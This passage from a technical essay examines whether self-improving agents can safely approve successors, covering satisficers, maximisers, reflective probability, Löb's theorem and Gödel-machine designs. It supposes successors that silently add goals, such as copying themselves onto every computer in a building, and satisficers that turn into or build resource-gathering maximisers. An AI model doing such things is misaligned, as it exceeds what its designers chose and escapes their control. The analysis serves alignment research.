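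The drawback is that the agent's goal now depends heavily on when someone presses the button, which did not matter to the original agent.

### Probabilities and infinite delay

An agent that reasons with probabilities can procrastinate too. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares mention that it is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. A forum post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, gives a simpler version. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probability that a program outputs 1, even if the program consults the oracle.

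Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses the button, and bᵢ the probability that agent i or a later agent does. Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, and otherwise may choose whether to press. If some bᵢ were less than 1, bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would press, making bᵢ equal to 1. Every bᵢ must therefore be 1. But the oracle's answers are still consistent if every aᵢ is 0, because each bᵢ then only has to equal bᵢ₊₁. In that case the oracle assigns probability 1 to the button being pressed, even though no agent ever presses it.

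One commenter on the post compared the paradox to a recursive definition with no base case. Each agent's argument lets it leave the button to its successor, and nothing in the argument guarantees that this ever stops. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in some quantity that must shrink with each successor, some agent presses the button. The commenter also doubted that infinite delay could happen in practice. The person who replied agreed that the problem depends on infinity and suggested making very late actions matter very little, as discounting does, but also asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

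The commenter is right that a deadline removes the paradox, but it doesn't make the agents press the button promptly. Suppose agents with Fallenstein's sound theories have until step 1,000. The agent at step 1,000 has to press, and its predecessor can prove that it will. By the same reasoning, every earlier agent may leave the button alone. If they all do, the goal depends entirely on the last agent. If an accident that the axioms leave out then stops that agent, no other agent is left to press the button before the deadline.

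### Permission to do nothing

A successor can also satisfy the criterion ∅ ∨ G by doing nothing, without reaching the goal. Suppose its verifier works perfectly but its suggester never suggests anything. The first three lines of the satisficer's proof still hold, and the fourth allows for inaction, so the predecessor may build it. In the register example the pay-off is then zero, as it would be if the agents kept building successors until time ran out without writing a number.

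Unlike the procrastinating agents, these agents have proved nothing false. They predicted that the result would be ∅ or G, and it is ∅, so moving to a sounder theory doesn't help. A quick test is whether a machine that does nothing would meet the criterion. If it would, the tiling proof establishes only safety, and any confidence that the successor will get something done has to come from elsewhere, such as its suggester's record on similar problems.

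A designer could tell the agent to look first for an action that provably achieves G, and to consider ∅ ∨ G only if that search fails. This helps with ordinary actions but not much with building successors, because a predecessor can rarely prove that its successor will succeed.

The choice of default also matters. In Fallenstein and Soares's version of the button problem, an agent that fails to find a proof presses the button, so it achieves the goal even without a proof. Hard problems don't have defaults like that, because if the designers had a simple fallback policy that solved the problem, they wouldn't need the rest of the agent.

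### Goals that successors add

Suppose a successor acts only when it has a proof of

do(b) → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B)),

where B is some further condition. Anything that satisfies ∅ ∨ (G ∧ B) also satisfies ∅ ∨ G. The predecessor can therefore go through the same five lines, drop B at the end, and approve the successor.

In the register example, B might be "the first register holds the larger number". The successor would then have to write 6 and 2 instead of 2 and 6, which is harmless. But B might also be "a copy of the successor is running on every computer in the building". The proof works equally well in both cases because it doesn't use B.

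Conditions that a successor adds tend to stay in later generations. An agent that requires G ∧ B can approve a successor that requires G ∧ B ∧ C, but it can't use this argument to approve one that requires only G, since G doesn't imply B. After ten generations, the agents could have ten conditions that no designer chose. If two of them conflict, no action can satisfy them all, and the agents do nothing from then on.

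Designers could demand a proof that the successor's criterion is equivalent to ∅ ∨ G. This would exclude a verifier that requires B, but not a suggester that produces the same behaviour by proposing only actions that bring B about. To rule that out, the designers would have to put whatever they care about into G.

### Lotteries that meet the threshold

A threshold of expected utility leaves room for behaviour that no sensible designer would accept. Suppose the threshold is 2·10¹⁵ and the agent has a plan that is certain to yield 10¹⁶. The agent could carry out the plan. It could also build a successor that consults a random device and carries out the plan with a probability of 30 per cent, does nothing with a probability of 60 per cent, and causes a loss of 10¹⁶ with a probability of 10 per cent. The expected utility of building this successor is

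0.3·10¹⁶ + 0.6·0 − 0.1·10¹⁶ = 2·10¹⁵,

which meets the threshold exactly.

The successor can pass with worse lotteries too, because it passes whenever p − q is at least 0.2, where p is the probability of the plan and q is the probability of the loss. For example, it passes with a 60 per cent chance of the plan and a 40 per cent chance of the loss. Raising the threshold to 9·10¹⁵ still permits a 5 per cent chance of the loss. Only a threshold of 10¹⁶ excludes the loss altogether, and if 10¹⁶ is the most the agent can get, a satisficer with that threshold has to do what a maximiser would do.

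Simon's strict satisficer, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, would reject all of these lotteries. It would also reject nearly everything else, because almost every real action has some possible bad outcome.

### Whether satisficers want to become maximisers

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that an agent that can rewrite its program is unlikely to remain a satisficer. It first explains why satisficing is attractive. A satisficer that values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9 meets its threshold once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips or keep counting the ones it has.

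But a self-modifying satisficer can also reach 9 by becoming a maximiser. If the satisficer has some plan that would reach the threshold, a maximiser with the same utility function would reach it too. Rewriting the program to maximise may be simpler than that plan, so an agent that takes the first acceptable action it finds may well find the rewrite first.

The argument shows that a satisficer may approve a maximiser. In the two-part design, the successor's suggester could collect every action for which it has a valid proof and submit the one with the highest utility. The verifier would be unchanged, so every action taken would still have a valid proof, and the five lines of the argument would still hold.

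A satisficer can approve a maximiser only if the maximiser is safe by the satisficer's own standard. In the register example, a maximiser of expected dollars with no verifier would act on a guess if it were more than about 98 per cent sure of it. It might then lose 1,000 dollars, which is neither ∅ nor G, so a satisficer that requires ∅ ∨ G can't approve this maximiser.

The discussion of Armstrong's post produced a case in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its standard. In a version with a threshold of 20, a coin toss gives the agent either 10 or an offer of 24, and if it refuses the offer it gets 30. If the agent remains a satisficer that accepts the first satisfactory offer, it will take the 24, so its expected utility before the toss is (10 + 24)/2 = 17, which is below the threshold. A maximiser would refuse the offer and get 30, so the agent can meet its standard by becoming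 one, which raises its expected utility to (10 + 30)/2 = 20.

This is a real result, but it is weaker than the post's title, because any successor that refuses 24 would be good enough, including a satisficer with a threshold of 25. Armstrong observed that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy before the toss would behave like a maximiser without rewriting anything, because only a strategy of refusing 24 reaches 20.

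Some commenters thought the dispute was about words. If the threshold applies to the utility the agent actually gets, we can define a new utility that is 1 when the threshold is reached and 0 otherwise. The satisficer maximises the expected value of this new utility, so it is already a maximiser. It may also keep counting its paperclips to become still more certain that there are enough. Armstrong had made much the same distinction between actual and expected utility at the start, and his argument concerns agents that are content with a level of expected utility.

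Another objection is based on Simon's reason for satisficing, which was the effort of looking for the best option. An agent that takes this effort into account has a reason not to become a maximiser that ignores it. One can answer that such an agent is maximising utility minus effort, in which case the dispute is again about terminology. A more worrying suggestion was that a satisficer might build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper might continue after the satisficer had what it needed. A rule against becoming a maximiser would also have to cover building one.

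None of this shows that a satisficer must prefer to become a maximiser. If its present design also meets the standard, the standard gives it no reason to prefer either design, and its choice depends on the order in which it searches. Armstrong's point that the rewrite is simple amounts to a claim that the search would find it early. That is plausible for an agent that already believes a maximiser would do well. It is weaker for an agent that needs proof, because to prove that a maximiser would reach 9, the agent has to show that some available plan is worth at least 9. The usual way to show this is to find such a plan, and the agent can then carry it out without becoming a maximiser.

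Armstrong kept working on the problem, posting "Satisficers' undefined behaviour" and "Defining a limited satisficer" in March 2015. Both are listed in *Satisficer*, the forum's index of posts on the subject.

### Permission and preservation

The proofs for satisficers show that if an agent builds a successor with its own design, the result will be acceptable. The agent is therefore permitted to build such a successor, but the proofs do not guarantee that it will. To show that the design lasts, a designer would have to prove that every successor the agent actually builds shares it. The satisficer's threshold is not enough to prove this, because it does not determine which acceptable successor the agent chooses.

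A maximiser that trusts its later self, in Demski and colleagues' sense, will change its design only if changing it and keeping it are tied. A satisficer treats all acceptable actions as tied, so it can change its design without preferring to.

A designer can break the tie with a rule that the agent keeps its design whenever that design meets the standard. This rule doesn't help in the coin toss, where the old design doesn't meet the standard. The designer could instead make design X part of the standard, so that the agent may build only successors that have it. X must then be loose enough to allow real improvements. The requirement must also apply to separate machines, or the agent can leave its own program unchanged and build a maximiser next to it.

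## Replacing the goal with a threshold of expected utility

A satisficer that must prove do(b) → (∅ ∨ G) can hardly ever bet, because almost any bet can lose. The first step towards expected utility is to keep the threshold but apply it to an average. Suppose the agent measures utility in dollars, and let EU(b) be the expected utility of taking action b, given what the agent knows. Its new criterion of action is

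EU(b) > 20.

The expected-utility threshold, like the old criterion, applies to a single action, so the agent still doesn't have to rank its options. But the satisficer's five-line proof no longer works, this time for a reason other than Löb's theorem.

### A coin that only the suggester has seen

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show the difficulty with a coin. An action pays 50 dollars if a fair coin has landed heads and 10 dollars if it has landed tails, so its expected utility is

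½ × 50 + ½ × 10 = 30.

(Their paper prints 25 dollars by mistake, but this doesn't affect the result because both figures are above 20.) The verifier knows that the coin is fair but hasn't seen how it landed, so it approves the action. The suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails, so the agent receives 10 dollars every time it acts.

The verifier correctly calculates the value of acting at a moment unrelated to the coin. But the predecessor needs the value of the action at the moments when the successor will take it, and the suggester chooses those moments. A verifier that knew the suggester's habits would infer from the proposal that the coin had landed tails, and would refuse. But the two-part design was attractive because it didn't require any knowledge of the suggester.

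Even partial information about the coin can let the suggester propose an action whose average value is below 20. Suppose the suggester gets a signal that is right with probability r, whichever way the coin landed, and proposes the action when the signal is "tails". The action is then worth 50(1 − r) + 10r = 50 − 40r on average, which falls below 20 once r exceeds 0.75. If the signal is pure noise, r is ½ and the average is still 30.

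The suggester doesn't have to be hostile either. Suppose the action is pulling a lever that happens to be unlocked only when the coin shows tails. A suggester that proposes the action whenever it finds the lever unlocked will deliver the same 10 dollars.

The general problem is that more evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion, whereas more premises never invalidate a logical proof. For example, heads is 50 per cent likely if we know only that a coin is fair, but impossible if we also know that it landed tails. A suggester can therefore gain by hiding a relevant fact, which it could not do when the verifier checked proofs.

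In the five-line proof, the predecessor can still get the first line from the successor's program: the successor takes b only if EU₀(b) > 20, where the subscript marks the successor's own expectation. For the second line, the predecessor would like to have

EU₀(b) > 20 → EU₁(b, given that the successor takes b) > 20.

The corresponding line in the argument about proofs was that T₀ is sound. Löb's theorem could keep the predecessor from proving that line, but the line was true as long as the successor's axioms were. The new line is false in the coin example, even though all the successor's probabilities are reasonable. An expectation depends on the evidence it is based on, whereas the truth of ∅ ∨ G doesn't depend on who proves it.

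The obvious repair is to let the verifier see the coin too, so that it approves the action only on heads, but this lowers the agent's average payoff. The agent now gets 50 dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 25, compared with 30 if it acts without looking. If the coin lands heads only 30 per cent of the time, the average is 15 for the informed agent and 22 for the ignorant one, so a predecessor with a threshold of 20 could approve the ignorant successor but not the informed one. The information lowers the average because the threshold makes the agent refuse 10 dollars and take nothing. A melioriser that compared the action with doing nothing would accept the 10. A satisficer's predecessor can avoid the effect by applying the threshold only to the cases in which the successor acts, which treats inaction as acceptable, just as ∅ ∨ G does.

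### Bridging axioms

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's workaround adds bridging axioms that connect the successor's expectations with the predecessor's. To see what these axioms must do, let v be the values of all the variables the successor has observed. Suppose the successor takes b only if EU₀(b | v) > 20, where EU₀(b | v) is its expectation given v. The predecessor can then reason along these lines.

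1. From the successor's design: if it takes b after observing v, then EU₀(b | v) > 20.
2. From the bridge: EU₀(b | v) = EU₁(b | v), so the successor's expectation is the one that the predecessor would have if it knew v.
3. From the completeness of v: learning that the successor chose b would not change EU₁(b | v).
4. From lines 1 to 3: whatever v and b turn out to be, if the successor takes b after observing v, the predecessor's expectation given both facts is above 20.
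5. From line 4, by averaging over v and b: given that the successor acts, the expected utility is above 20.

The argument satisfies the Vingean principle because the predecessor doesn't need to know which v the successor will observe or which b it will choose.

Line 3 holds only because the successor has already observed every variable relevant to utility. In the coin example, v has to include how the coin landed. If it doesn't, lines 1 and 2 still hold, with both expectations equal to 30, but line 3 fails because the successor's choice reveals that the coin shows tails.

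This is a severe restriction. If an agent has observed everything relevant to utility, there may be no uncertainty left to average over. The expected utility of an action is then just its utility, and "the result is worth more than 20 dollars" could serve as the goal G of an ordinary satisficer.

The restriction also makes the design hard to pass on. Building a successor is an action, so a predecessor with the same design must observe every relevant variable before it builds one. In the argument above, the predecessor had not yet observed v, so it did not meet the condition it imposed on its successor. An agent that did meet the condition could build only successors that would learn nothing relevant, but learning is one of the main reasons to build a successor.

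A weaker condition would be enough in principle. An unobserved variable is harmless if the suggester has no information about it, as with a coin tossed after the agent has acted. But the predecessor would then have to establish what the suggester can know, and the approach was supposed to avoid any need to examine the suggester.

Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 design meets the weaker condition by construction. Their suggester has seen only the observation o, which the criterion already takes into account. The suggester may have thought for much longer than the verifier, but the extra thinking can't overturn the verdict, because EU(o, a) is a definite number and a proof that it is at least as large as another number remains valid.

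The drawback is that the agent needs such a proof. Suppose the pay-off depends on a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't had time to compute the digit might reasonably treat 0 and 1 as equally likely and want to bet. If its criterion requires a proof about the actual pay-off, it can't bet. If the criterion lets it act on its estimate, a suggester that has computed the digit can exploit it as before. This time the designer can't fix the problem by adding an observation to v, because the suggester has observed nothing that the verifier hasn't.

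### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The bridging step requires the predecessor to reason about another agent's probabilities. If the two agents share a design, the predecessor has to reason about probabilities like its own, and self-reference becomes a problem again. Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem rules out the most direct approach. No consistent theory that contains arithmetic can define a predicate True for which True('φ') ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ in the theory's language, because "this sentence is not true" would then be true exactly when it is not.

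Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They used probability in place of truth. Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

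P(φ) on the left is the number that P actually assigns to φ. The expression a < P('φ') < b on the right is a sentence about P, to which P also assigns a probability. The interval is open (it excludes its endpoints), so an agent that satisfies the principle knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but need not know them exactly.

The missing exactness prevents the liar's paradox. Let Q be a sentence equivalent to P('Q') < 0.3, or informally, "you assign me less than 30%".

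- If P(Q) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this by the reflection principle. It would then be certain of Q, so P(Q) would be 1.
- If P(Q) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Q is false, so P(Q) would be 0.

Both cases are contradictory, so P(Q) is exactly 0.3. The agent is certain that its probability for Q lies between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on. It also assigns a 30 per cent probability to the value being slightly below 0.3. These beliefs are compatible only because the agent is certain of each interval separately, not of all of them at once. It assigns a probability of at most 70 per cent to the general statement "for every n, the value differs from 0.3 by less than 1/n".

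The proof that a suitable P exists applies a fixed-point theorem to the assignments that obey the laws of probability and give the axioms of the base theory probability 1. Such an assignment is right about P if, whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, it gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. The aim is to find a P that is right about itself. If P(Q) is below 0.3, every assignment that is right about P gives Q probability 1, and if P(Q) is above 0.3, every such assignment gives Q probability 0. If P(Q) is exactly 0.3, an assignment can be right about P and give Q any probability, including 0.3, so P can be right about itself. With closed intervals, an assignment that is right about P would have to give probability 1 to the statement that P('Q') is exactly 0.3. It would then give Q probability 0, so no P could be right about itself.

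A proof of this kind shows that P exists but gives no way to compute it, and Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible. The principle also leaves many values of P undetermined. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) set out to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to analyse the truth-teller, a sentence that asserts its own truth. One probabilistic truth-teller is a sentence H that is equivalent to P('H') > 0.3. An agent can satisfy the principle while giving H a probability of 0, 1 or exactly 0.3. Löb's theorem leaves no such choice for Henkin's sentence, the corresponding sentence about proof, which must be provable.

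The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. If it were certain of this, and also that its probabilities obey the usual laws, it could go through the two cases above and conclude that its probability for Q is exactly 0.3. Since 0.3 isn't below 0.3, it would also conclude that Q is false and give Q probability 0, which contradicts P(Q) being 0.3. So an agent of this kind can't be certain that a copy of itself satisfies the principle either, even though the copy does.

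The theorem concerns a single, fixed assignment of probabilities. A designer would still have to add observations, a way of learning from them, actions and successors.

### The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem

Armstrong asked in 2013 what happens to Löb's theorem if a high probability takes the place of a proof. Let T be the theory in which an agent reasons about P. The probabilistic version would be that, for any r greater than 0,

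if T ⊢ (P('φ') ≥ r) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Armstrong's counterexample takes φ to be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that "0 ≠ 1" has a probability of at least 0.99. Suppose T also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Then it can prove that "0 = 1" has a probability of at most 0.01. The claim P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9 is therefore one that T can refute, and since a false claim implies anything, T proves

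(P('0 = 1') ≥ 0.9) → 0 = 1.

The probabilistic theorem would then let T prove 0 = 1. The same argument works for every other positive r, so the theorem fails for all of them.

No similar argument works for proofs. T can prove that "0 ≠ 1" has a proof, but it can't prove that "0 = 1" has none, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. A sentence and its negation can't both be likely, because their probabilities add up to 1. A theory that can prove this about P can therefore reach its conclusion without proving its own consistency.

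The usual proof of Löb's theorem also fails, at the step that used □φ → □□φ. The probabilistic counterpart needs a margin e, which can be arbitrarily small but must be positive. If φ has a probability of at least r, then it is nearly certain that φ has a probability of at least r − e. Suppose T proves that φ is true if its probability is at least 0.8, and let L be equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.90, then φ". With e = 0.01, the proof goes as follows.

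1. Suppose P('L') ≥ 0.91.
2. The conditional that is equivalent to L then has a probability of at least about 0.91.
3. By the weakened rule, it is nearly certain that P('L') ≥ 0.90.
4. From lines 2 and 3, φ has a probability of about 0.91 or more. This is above 0.8, so φ is true.
5. So if P('L') ≥ 0.91, then φ.

To derive L, the proof would need 0.90 instead of 0.91 in line 5. It doesn't cover the case in which the probability of L is at least 0.90 but less than 0.91. A smaller e narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids Löb's theorem through a similar gap, with κ − 1 in place of κ. Armstrong drew the corollary that a coherent system can't both have the rule without the margin and know that its probabilities add up to 1.

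The counterexample assumes that a theory can consistently contain this knowledge about P. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a forum post about a related theorem, uses two axioms that provide similar self-knowledge and leaves open whether they can be added consistently. The assumption is unnecessary for Christiano and colleagues' P if "T proves" is replaced with "P gives probability 1 to". P gives probability 0 to 0 = 1, so by the reflection principle it gives probability 1 to the statement that this probability is below 0.1, or below any other positive number. It therefore gives probability 1 to the conditional in Armstrong's counterexample, and also to the negation of 0 = 1.

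Löb's original theorem still holds for proofs in T, even when the proofs are about probabilities. An agent that may take action b only if it has a proof in T that EU(b) > 20 therefore faces the full Löbian obstacle when it wants to build a successor with the same rule. Armstrong's observation helps an agent only if the agent acts directly on its probabilities, without requiring a proof about them.

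Armstrong left open a version in which the condition P('φ') ≥ r becomes P('φ') > 0, but he didn't consider this a serious flaw. A system that knows its probabilities only approximately can rarely rule out a tiny positive value, so the condition is almost always true, and it would be unsurprising if whatever the condition implied were also true.

Some relatives of Löb's theorem may also hold for probabilities. Payor's lemma states that if T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves one probabilistic version and conjectures that some translation of the lemma works for many approaches to self-referential probability, but describes its theorem as very limited evidence for the conjecture. The lemma causes no problem when φ is 0 = 1, because T can prove the inner conditional and so would already have to prove 0 = 1 to meet the lemma's condition.

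### Copies and better-informed successors

Armstrong thought that identical probabilistic systems could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small bound. This is plausible for exact copies with the same evidence. By the reflection principle, an agent that gives φ a probability of 0.95 is certain that a copy's probability for φ lies between 0.949 and 0.951. If each handover in a line of copies loses a little precision, the agents can allow a loss of 0.005 at the first, 0.0025 at the second, and half the previous amount at each one after that, so that the total loss never exceeds 0.01.

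But such an agent hardly relies on its copy, because it gives φ a probability of 0.95 on its own evidence and knows that the copy agrees. To trust a successor that has learned more, it needs a rule of deference under which its own probability for φ, given that the successor assigns φ a probability of p, is also p. The reflection principle doesn't imply this rule. A successor with a faulty sensor might know its own probabilities perfectly and still be right about only 60 per cent of the claims that it considers 95 per cent likely. Armstrong's argument removes one reason for thinking that justified deference is impossible, but a designer would still have to prove that a particular successor deserves it.

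The coin is a problem even for a predecessor that has good reason to defer to its successor's verifier. The verifier assigns heads a probability of 50 per cent, which is accurate over many tosses. But the coin never shows heads when the successor acts. The predecessor therefore has to defer to probabilities that account for everything that influenced the choice of action, including any information the suggester has.

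An agent can also be wrongly certain about the future in a way that no single successor's evidence would reveal. This happens in the procrastination paradox, which affects Christiano's logic, and a threshold of expected utility does not prevent it. Suppose pressing a button is worth 30 dollars whenever it happens, and every agent is certain that a later one will press it. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 30 dollars at every step, so every agent may leave it alone. If they all do, nobody ever collects the money.

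## What maximising requires that a threshold does not

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered three standards for agents that act on expected utility and found a problem with each. They thought satisficing was probably beyond repair, since a threshold admits successors that gamble at random as long as their average result meets it. Maximising rules out such gambles whenever something better is available, but no real agent can do it. Meliorising, or switching to whatever is shown to be better than the present plan, seemed to them flawed but open to improvement.

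### A floor for one successor and a ceiling for the others

To approve a successor, a satisficer only needs to establish a lower bound on what that successor will achieve. Fallenstein and Soares's two-part design makes this fairly easy, because a successor with that design is worth at least as much as its fallback policy, whatever its suggester is like.

A maximiser also needs an upper bound on what every other successor it could build would achieve. Suppose successor A has a fallback worth 20 dollars and successor B has one worth 10. A guarantees more, but B may have a much better suggester that regularly finds actions worth 35. The predecessor can justify building A only if it can show that B won't achieve more. B's verifier doesn't establish this, because it blocks only bad actions. The predecessor would have to prove that B's suggester can't find better actions, which is difficult because,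 under the Vingean principle, it can't foresee what the suggester will find.

The number of alternatives makes this worse. A successor is a program, and there are more than 10³⁰ programs of at most 100 bits, which is far too short for a useful agent. The predecessor can dismiss some programs in groups, such as all those that never send a signal to the motors. But other programs search for a solution and act only if they find one. To show that the value of such a program is low, the predecessor may have to prove that the search will never succeed.

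Some problems have a known maximum pay-off. In the register example, no result pays more than 20 dollars, so a successor that is certain to earn 20 is at least as good as any other. The predecessor doesn't have to examine the alternatives, but only because the maximum pay-off can serve as a threshold.

### Actions the agent will not take

An agent that reasons about its own choice can pick the worse option even when it has only two. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent uses Löb's theorem to prove that taking the ten-dollar bill would yield nothing, so it takes the five. What it proved about the ten is true only because it doesn't take the ten.

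A predecessor can reject a good successor in the same way. Suppose it can build successor A, worth 22, or successor B, worth 35. It builds B unless it finds a proof of "if I build A I get 22, and if I build B I get 0". By the same argument such a proof exists, so the predecessor builds A without having learned anything about B's program.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the underlying difficulty as having to optimise an environment that is not a function. In the textbook picture, the environment is a function f from actions to outcomes, and the agent stands outside it and compares the outcomes of two actions, f(five) and f(ten). An agent that is part of its environment doesn't have such a function, because the environment already contains the agent's own program, which outputs one particular action. If the program is deterministic and outputs "five", supposing that it outputs "ten" contradicts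 the facts, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. One might define the value of taking the ten as the average outcome given that the agent takes it, using

P(gets 10 | takes ten) = P(gets 10 and takes ten) / P(takes ten).

An agent that is certain it will take the five gives "takes ten" a probability of 0, so the right-hand side is 0/0. It can then hold any belief about the ten. Experience won't correct a false one, because the agent never takes the ten.

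A designer could make the agent sometimes choose at random, so that every action has a probability of at least one per cent. The conditional probabilities are then defined, and the agent will eventually learn that taking the ten yields 10 dollars. It will still take the five one time in a hundred, which lowers its average from 10 dollars to 9.95. The loss is small when the choice is between bills, but it could be enormous when the choice is between successors. The agent would sometimes have to build a successor that it had every reason to think disastrous, and it might not be able to undo the result.

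### Better than the present program

A melioriser compares each proposal only with continuing as it is. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) presented in *Gödel Machines* as a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that includes the cost of computation. The searcher tests pairs of a rewriting program and a proof, looking for a proof that running the program now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

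Schmidhuber's machine still has to assign a value to a course of action it won't take. It can do this because its utility function is defined for any state of the machine and its environment, which lets the proof compare two states that differ only in whether the rewrite happens. In effect, the axioms supply the function that Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent lacks.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate the flaw in meliorising with an asteroid that is about to kill all 7 billion people on Earth. The agent's present plan would save nobody, so a melioriser may adopt a plan that saves 1,000 people. If that plan uses up the only rocket that could have deflected the asteroid, almost everyone dies because the agent stopped looking too soon. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 billion would have kept looking, but it would also have let the 1,000 die if nobody could deflect the asteroid.

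The Gödel machine avoids this mistake because it has a more demanding baseline. Schmidhuber points out that the utility of leaving the code alone already takes into account every rewrite that the unmodified machine might find later. Saving everyone is 7 million times as good as saving 1,000 people, so if further search has more than a one in 7 million chance of producing a plan that saves everyone, continuing to search is worth more than the plan that saves 1,000. If its axioms are true, the machine can't prove otherwise. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, relative to its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

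But suppose the 1,000 really are the most that anyone can save. To act, the machine has to prove that its own further search has less than a one in 7 million chance of success. Maximising is so hard because it requires proofs like this, which put an upper limit on what a program will find. If the machine can't finish the proof in time, it will still be searching when the asteroid arrives. Fallenstein and Soares recommended a simple fallback policy to avoid such proofs, but a simple fallback may be easy to beat, which brings back the original problem. A designer could compromise by making the agent search for a fixed time before it accepts any improvement, but would have to choose that time without knowing what a longer search would find.

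Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time or memory. For some environments and utility functions, it will never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. He thought this was no cause for worry, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But engineers constantly improve programs without proving that the new version is better.

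### Tests in place of proofs

Engineers usually rely on tests, and so do several recent systems inspired by the Gödel machine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes one that starts with a single coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. The system repeatedly selects an agent from the archive to add a suggested feature to its own code. The system then scores the resulting agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such systems, the first agent ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could only run commands and edit files.

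The agents can't rewrite the process that keeps the archive and selects the parents, so the system has a fixed top level and never has to approve a new acceptance rule.

In their 2025 work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score on a coding benchmark poorly predicts how well its descendants improve. This casts doubt on the argument for using such a benchmark, which is that an agent that changes its own code is doing a coding task, so a better score shows that it is also better at improving itself. Their alternative measure, clade-level metaproductivity, combines the performance of all of an agent's descendants.

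An agent with a higher present score can have weaker descendants. Suppose agent X scores 50 per cent and none of its descendants scores above 52, while agent Y scores 40 and its descendants reach 70. A system that selects by present score continues from X. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes one such system, SICA, which picks the agent with the best benchmark result to make the next change. The Gödel machine would choose Y if the later results counted for enough in its utility function, which covers everything that follows from a rewrite.

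Wang and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a system with access to the true value of their measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from descendants it has already built and tested. This is practical for coding agents in a controlled setting, where a bad descendant just gets a low score. It doesn't help a predecessor that must establish that a successor will be safe before building it.

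### What an automatic check can guarantee

Tests and proofs are both gates, procedures that decide whether to accept a proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what a gate can guarantee if it must always reach a decision. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. No gate that always reaches a decision can be both if programs may run for any length of time.

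Their proof scores a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that scores 0, and suppose that a sound and complete gate exists. A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's lets a program use its own code, so we can write a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts, it has approved a program that is no better than p, so it is not sound. If it rejects, it has missed an improvement, so it is not complete. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can decide non-trivial questions about what other programs compute.

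They also show that some natural ways round the result fail. No procedure can return an improvement from every list that contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. Letting the gate toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either, because we could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and adopt the more probable verdict, which would give us a gate that is never wrong.

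A satisficer can manage with a gate that is sound but incomplete. If the gate rejects a good successor, the agent loses an opportunity but still meets its standard. A maximiser also needs completeness, because an agent that rejects the best available option isn't maximising.

Comparison also makes it harder to prove that a proposal deserves acceptance. A gate that accepts only proposals with valid proofs, as the Gödel machine's does, is sound if its axioms are true, but it must miss infinitely many improvements. When scores are 0 or 1, proving that q is better than p means proving that q scores 1 and p scores 0. If q scores 1, running it for long enough will show this. But p may score 0 because it runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever.

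A satisficer that requires a score of 1 doesn't need the claim about p. So in this setting, the satisficer's claim has a proof whenever it is true, but the melioriser's claim sometimes has none even when it is true.

A gate can be sound and complete if the designers limit how long each program may run and how many proposals there are. The gate then runs every proposal and records which ones succeed within the limit. The program that does the opposite of the verdict is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes longer than the limit, so the program scores 0.

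However, the gate now measures success within the time limit, which may not be what the designers want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that get better by this measure while getting worse at the task. In the following version, a program solves each of six problems quickly, slowly or not at all.

| Program | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Score with time limit | True score |
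|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

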